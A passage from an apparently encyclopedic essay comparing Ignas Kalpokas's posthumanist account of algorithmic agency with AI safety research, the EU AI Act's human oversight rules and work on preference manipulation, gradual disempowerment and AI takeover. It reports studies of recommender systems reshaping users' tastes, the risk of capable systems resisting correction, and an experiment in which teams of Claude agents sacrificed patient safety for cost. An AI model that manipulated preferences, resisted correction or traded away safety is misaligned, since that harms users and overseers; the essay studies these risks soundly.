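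Unequal information isn't enough to make influence manipulative, since good doctors know more than their patients and don't manipulate them. It also matters whether the steering serves the person, which is hard to judge if the feed helped to create her wants. Spinoza offers a possible test in the *Ethics*, where he says that a pleasure can be excessive if it affects one part of the body so strongly that the body becomes less able to be affected in other ways. A feed that leaves the commuter less able to read, sleep or talk to her neighbours would fail this test even if she enjoyed every minute. Kalpokas already relies on Spinoza, so he could adopt the test without bringing back the liberal subject.

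Kalpokas would have to soften his claim about self-mastery, however. If the commuter can notice and change what she is doing more easily with one feed than with another, then self-mastery comes in degrees and is not an illusion "all the way". He leaves some room for this when he writes that datafication has turned the self into a set of interfaces that "ultimately somehow connect to the core", since a self with a core has something that manipulation could damage.

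### Love as a remedy

According to Žekevičius, Kalpokas concluded in 2019 that universal love, for people and their surroundings, is the only way to resist the imbalance of power between platforms and people. He thought it might also be the only truly radical act in a desensitised world, and that future programmers should base their algorithms on love instead of the logic of optimisation.

Žekevičius doubts that private companies would want to build such software unless they could make money from love, and he wonders whether the Vatican might be interested. Governments could try to compel the companies, but Kalpokas doubts that law, as traditionally understood, can regulate algorithmic governance. The remedy would then depend on the goodwill of the companies whose power it is meant to resist.

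There is also a technical difficulty, because a feed has to rank videos by some measure. Engineers who cared about the commuter might ask her each week whether her time was well spent and train the software to get more positive answers, but this would still be optimisation. Love could change the target, and it might lead engineers to show her what the feed had left out, but the software would still need a target.

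Žekevičius also finds it hard to tell how Kalpokas's view of algorithmic governance differs from the views of the many authors he quotes, though he allows that this may be a matter of style. The same is true of *Joy to the World*, which takes hypernudging from Yeung, homeostasis from Damasio, and much of its argument about emotional communities from the media scholar Zizi Papacharissi. Kalpokas mostly adds the connection between these ideas, using pleasure to link the competition for attention to the steering of behaviour. Žekevičius still recommends the book he reviewed as an introduction for students and new researchers, and calls it the first fuller study by a Lithuanian academic of what algorithmic systems do to individuals.

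### AI and the choices that "we" make

Kalpokas's later work on AI deals more directly with values. In "Unsustainable Anthropocentrism", his chapter in the 2023 collection *Intelligent and Autonomous*, he asks whether people are now "posthuman by design". Boychenko, who lists the chapter in her review, reads the collection as showing that autonomous AI systems challenge traditional ideas of agency, responsibility and freedom, and so create a need for new moral judgements.

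In *Societies at an AI Crossroads*, Kalpokas and Kalpokienė argue against the belief that AI is taking societies down a single path of inevitable progress. The dominant view in the fields they discuss usually equates new technology with progress. For each field, they compare this view with critical alternatives and identify the choices that remain. They argue that ideological and economic assumptions shape these choices and that talk of inevitability often hides them. Kalpokas says "AI is always a decision" in Vytautas Magnus University's *A Book About Societies at AI Crossroads*.

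The value conflicts in the book include those between efficiency and plurality and between moral blindness and care. The two writers also object to the idea that whatever is technically possible must be done. For example, an education ministry might consider giving every pupil the same AI tutor. The tutor might cut costs and raise test scores, but a whole generation might also learn history from one source. A minister who says schools must adopt it because the technology is coming anyway has not addressed whether the gain is worth the loss.

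The minister could reply that refusing AI is difficult. A school can decline the tutor but can't stop pupils from using chatbots at home, and a company that goes without AI may lose customers to one that uses it. These pressures don't make the outcome inevitable, but often only many people acting together can change it, so "AI is always a decision" applies more to a parliament than to a pupil.

Authorship connects this work with Kalpokas's earlier ideas about agency. He and Kalpokienė wrote a joint article on AI art and anthropocentric law, *Creative encounters of a posthuman kind*, and their 2025 book has a chapter on "(re)locating the author". Copyright rewards people for creative work and encourages them to do more of it, but software needs no reward or encouragement. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright.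 But the person who wrote the prompt, the engineers who built the model and the artists whose work was used to train it may all have contributed to an AI-generated picture. The idea that agency belongs to mixtures describes this situation well, but it doesn't help a court decide who should be paid.

In the 2025 book, Kalpokas and Kalpokienė also invite readers to take an active part in choosing the future of their societies and of humanity. This is surprising from someone who had called self-mastery an illusion, although it may reflect Kalpokienė's views as much as his. Much of it is compatible with his position in 2019, since anyone who denies that algorithms are masters should also deny that technology dictates the future. The "we" who choose could even be a mixture of humans and non-humans, as when a parliament decides with the help of statistics, voting rules and computers, and the decision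 can't be attributed to any single member.

But choosing between efficiency and plurality requires weighing reasons, which frosts and network cables can't do. The appeal therefore gives humans a task that most other parts of the mixture can't perform. A flat ontology permits this but doesn't explain what makes humans suited to the task. The appeal at least shifts the emphasis from how little people control to how they should use the control they have.

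Kalpokas's account of the loop makes the appeal to choose harder to act on. If feeds help form what people want and believe, perhaps including the belief that AI is inevitable, they also influence the choice people are asked to make. The appeal makes sense only if people can still notice this influence and resist it, and in 2021 Kalpokas came close to denying that they can.

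## Comparison with human-centred AI safety and AI ethics

The abstracts of Kalpokas's articles on agency do not mention AI safety or alignment. Neither does the publisher's description of the 2025 book by Kalpokas and Kalpokienė, although the book has chapters on AI persons and robot wars. He doesn't seem to have compared his ideas with safety research, so his position in this comparison is inferred from what he writes about agency.

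Much of AI safety research aims for alignment and control. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) defines alignment as making AI systems consistent with human norms and preferences. It also reports a general desire that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, stay under human control and exist only to serve human needs. Control means that people can stop or correct a system even when it doesn't do what they want. This matters because developers may not notice that a system has learned the wrong goal, and a capable enough system might resist correction once they do.

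The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives a related aim legal force. Article 1 lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes, but the Act does not define "human-centric", as the legal scholar Krištofík (2026) notes in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The expert group whose guidelines informed the Act defined a human-centric approach as one that seeks to make human values central to how people develop, use and monitor AI, and gave human beings "a unique and inalienable moral status".

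Article 14 also requires companies to build high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

### Three claims in one term

"Human-centred" can mean that humans matter most, that humans should decide, or that humans are the main cause of what happens. Suppose a hospital uses software to rank its emergency patients. A doctor could believe that the ranking should serve the patients and that she should have the last word. She could also believe that the software, the shortage of beds and the layout of the patient records affect who gets seen first more than her decisions do.

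Kalpokas clearly denies the claim about causes. When he wrote in 2020 that humans can no longer be the "prime referents" of research, he was discussing how to explain communication. His flat ontology doesn't settle whether humans matter most, because someone can refuse to rank what exists and still rank whose suffering counts. He seems to accept that humans should decide, at least in his 2025 book, where he invites readers to help choose the future of their societies.

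Safety researchers hardly need the claim Kalpokas denies. When they fear losing control, they partly fear that humans will stop being the main cause of what happens. Someone who thought this impossible would have little reason to worry about an AI takeover.

Kalpokas's claim that self-mastery is an illusion is a bigger problem for human-centred AI safety and AI ethics. If a system has shaped what a person wants, letting that person decide may do little to protect them.

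### Whose preferences should AI serve?

Consider again the commuter whose feed moved from gardening to crime, and suppose she rates one video a day out of ten. At first she gives gardening videos 7 and crime videos 4. If the app shows her only crime for a month, her tastes reverse, and from then on she gives crime 9 and gardening 4. If it shows her only gardening, her tastes stay as they were. The totals after three 30-day months depend on which tastes do the judging:

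| Whose judgement counts | Gardening throughout | Crime throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes on each day | 630 | 660 |
| Her tastes at the start | 630 | 360 |
| Her tastes at the end | 630 | 810 |

A system that maximises the total of her daily ratings over three months would show her crime. Over two months it would show her gardening, which would total 420 against 390 for crime, because the gain from changing her tastes would come too late to make up for a month of low ratings. Nobody has to deceive her, and she ends up happy with the result. A system instructed to serve her preferences could maximise either total.

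Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most alignment methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead represent the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, with a variable θ that the AI's actions can change. Each objective in the table is a sum of rewards R_θ over time. The first uses the θ at each moment, the second uses the starting θ, and the third uses the final θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach.

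They argue that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over time come closest to using the tastes of each moment. The standard way of training chatbots on human judgements comes closest to using the final tastes, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Using people's starting tastes can trap them, even though it looks safer. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them.

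Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every reachable version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing. If doing nothing leaves the commuter with gardening, this rule forbids the switch to crime, because her original self scores the switch at 360 and doing nothing at 630. But the rule could also stop a system from helping someone out of a conspiracy theory if their present self objected.

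Newer work tries to limit influence without forbidding it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping both how far a system may shift a person's preferences over a period and how fast. It treats preference change as natural and focuses mainly on large or rapid shifts that the system causes. In the commuter's case, a limit of one point a month would rule out the jump from 4 to 9, although the paper compares whole patterns of preference rather than single ratings. Another proposal, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), uses the term "preference laundering" for a system's own objectives becoming part of what the user wants.

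These researchers take seriously the feedback loop that worries Kalpokas, and they still aim to serve people. Their approach doesn't assume that anyone was ever fully self-governing. Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed without it. Without the feed, friends, newspapers and the weather would still have shaped the commuter's tastes. Kalpokas could therefore be right that nobody forms preferences alone, and it would still make sense to ask what the feed changed.

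His stronger challenge is to the baseline. If the commuter uses six apps that all adjust to her and to one another, it is hard to say what she would have wanted without one of them. *Constructive Alignment* partly recognises this, saying that the appropriate baseline depends on cultural and developmental context.

### One system or a whole arrangement

In conventional accounts of an AI catastrophe, AI systems rapidly seize control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts these with newer scenarios in which people lose power gradually. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for this in 2025.

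Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some influence even over institutions that don't care about them. If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less. A company that refuses to automate may lose to one that automates, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. It may then regulate those companies less, which speeds up the process. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way without any sudden jump in AI capabilities.

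This is close to how Kalpokas explains things, because the danger comes from how companies, states, markets and software affect one another. But the scenario is still human-centred in the other two senses. It would be a catastrophe because humans matter and would no longer make the decisions. A flat description of the same world could include every change without giving a reason to regret it, so Kalpokas would have to add the concern for human values that appears elsewhere in his work.

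The scenario doesn't depend on the liberal subject either, since what people lose is collective influence over institutions.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots in practice, describes how individual use could lead to the wider scenario. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone because they are faster or more capable, even if their work expresses different values. Important economic and cultural work would then drift away from human values. In the paper, whether deference to AI is bad depends on whether it leads to distorted beliefs or "inauthentic" value judgements. The authenticity test is harder to combine with Kalpokas's views, since it seems to require some way of telling which values are really a person's own.

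*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises the gradual accounts for sharing the assumption that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė object to a similar assumption in public debate. Their objection is useful here because a society that can still slow or redirect AI has a way to avoid the scenario.

None of this makes a sudden takeover less likely. One part of a mixture of humans and algorithms could still come to dominate the rest, and Kalpokas's emphasis on influence in many directions could make researchers slower to notice this.

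### Responsibility in a team

If humans and algorithms share agency, a company might argue that they share the blame too. Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024), in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, report a related argument by the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that technology shapes the people who write with it, so authorship is spread across humans and non-humans, and no autonomous author is the sole source of a text or can answer for it alone.

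A company's lawyers could use posthumanist theory to help the company avoid blame, though posthumanists don't generally want this. *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025), for example, calls for resistance to monopolies and to the centralisation of technological power.

An experiment with AI agents shows what can happen when responsibility is spread across a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to single agents and to teams of nine. In each team, a project manager split the job into eight parts, one for each of eight coders, who could not message one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic.

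One job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both, so they had to trade safety against money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which averages $1,080 across all 100 patients before any other costs.

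Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second job, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Nobody could have predicted these results by testing only a single agent or only one job.

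To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts. In the sepsis job with Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished software less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage in that job. They accounted for much less of its advantage in the recommender job. The model that read the transcripts also had information about how each run ended, which might have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

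Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat or having agents review one another's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out safety requirements for the whole system. Unlike the lead, the document seems to have worked by making coders more cautious rather than by getting them to test more.

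The results support Kalpokas on how to explain outcomes. The same model behaved more or less safely depending on how the team was organised, so examining the model alone would have missed the problem. The results count against the further idea that, because everyone contributes to an outcome, it is enough for everyone to share responsibility for it.

But Kalpokas doesn't have to accept that idea, and the experiment does not refute his view of agency. A safety lead is effective because of its position in relation to the other agents on the team. The teams also consisted only of Claude models, with no humans, and the researchers measured whether agents acted on a problem, not who deserved blame for it.

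The company's excuse depends on the premise that only the sole author of an outcome can be responsible for it. This is often untrue in law. Employers, for example, can be liable for harm their employees cause at work. The premise fits the liberal subject better than it fits posthumanism, so a posthumanist has good reason to reject it. The people who design a team of agents can be responsible for leaving out a safety lead even if no single agent caused the harm.

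### The dispute over Europe's approach

Krištofík applies posthumanist ideas directly to the AI Act. He doesn't cite Kalpokas, but he draws on Braidotti and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and finds Spinoza's influence in both. Floridi was a member of the EU's expert group and later called its human-centric approach "anachronistic" and "trivially true".

Krištofík argues that the EU defines the human in opposition to the machine and as the liberal subject. Article 14 then assumes a person who stands apart from an AI system and can control it. Krištofík thinks this kind of oversight is nearly impossible to achieve for opaque machine-learning systems. Such oversight can also hide the people most affected. His example is the debate over autonomous weapons, where attention to "meaningful human control" leaves out those who live under the drones. The expert group's definition includes nature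 only as part of "the human ecosystem".

He proposes reading Article 14 as a duty to keep the whole network of people and machines accountable. Developers would have to be transparent, monitoring would continue while the system was in use, and many of the people involved would need to understand it. A single person approving outputs would not be enough. He cites a study of AI in courts by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella as evidence that accountability improves when courts fully incorporate AI into their work instead of treating it as an outside tool. He insists that his approach still protects dignity, autonomy and fundamental rights, and does so better because it also protects the networks people depend on.

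Kalpokas is right that an official who approves hundreds of outputs a day may control very little. But he describes the required oversight as absolute, whereas Article 14 covers only high-risk systems and adjusts the measures to the risk. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, so its drafters recognised that the system can influence the people overseeing it.

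Lawmakers could also adopt Kalpokas's practical measures without his philosophy. He takes from Floridi the idea that everything with an informational character has equal inherent value, which means that humans do not matter most. He gives no rule for cases in which, say, a patient's privacy conflicts with the completeness of a database. The experiment with AI teams also suggests that a network in which everyone is accountable may still need someone with the authority to stop the system, and Article 14 requires such a person.

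Tzimas (2025), in *Legal anthropocentrism at crossroads*, defends the legal line between humans and everything else. Human rights treaties give rights to every member of the "human family", so the law must define who belongs to it. He adds that the line doesn't subordinate everything else to human interests, since many legal systems already recognise animals and nature as subjects of law. The line also doesn't have to depend on the liberal subject, since a newborn has human rights but cannot govern itself.

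In *Us and artificial intelligence*, an essay that came out of a two-day workshop at the University of Valencia, Guglielmo, Ahrweller and colleagues (2025) offer a humanism mainly about political power. They argue that market logics push AI towards efficiency, prediction and optimisation at the expense of democratic participation, plural forms of knowledge and the environment. The problems they identify include that supposedly participatory processes exclude some people and that AI systems acquire authority as sources of knowledge. They want people to reclaim agency, which they think requires changes in social relations as well as better software and regulation.

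The word "reclaim" implies that some people have power that others lack. Suppose a town council buys software that predicts which families need a social worker, and consults residents only after signing the contract. The residents, the council and the software are all parts of one mixture, but that description leaves out the residents' main complaint, that nobody asked them in time. The Valencia workshop could set an agenda for giving people like them a say, but it couldn't show how much participation AI has already displaced.

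Krištofík agrees with Guglielmo and colleagues on much of policy, including the need for wider participation and more attention to the environment. They disagree about whether a theory that puts humans at the centre helps or hinders these aims.

*Humanism strikes back?* (2025) observes that posthumanist scholars appear to have embraced generative AI because it can unsettle humanist ideas, and warns that they could end up promoting technologies that strengthen those ideas. One reason is that people tend to anthropomorphise AI. A chatbot that calls itself "I", gives reasons and seems to hold steady opinions looks a lot like the separate, rational individual of liberal thought.

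The article argues that posthumanists should treat technical development that humans don't supervise as different in kind from other material agency. Kalpokas could accept this difference as something researchers might discover about AI, but building it into a flat ontology would be awkward for him.

The linguist Emily Bender, whose work Celis Bueno and Markelj criticise as anthropocentric, also warns against anthropomorphising language models. She fears that blurring the boundary between humans and machines will lead people to treat one another as less than human. Posthumanists who doubt that boundary still have a reason to distrust chatbots that companies design to sound like people, because these chatbots make the liberal subject look like the natural form of intelligence.
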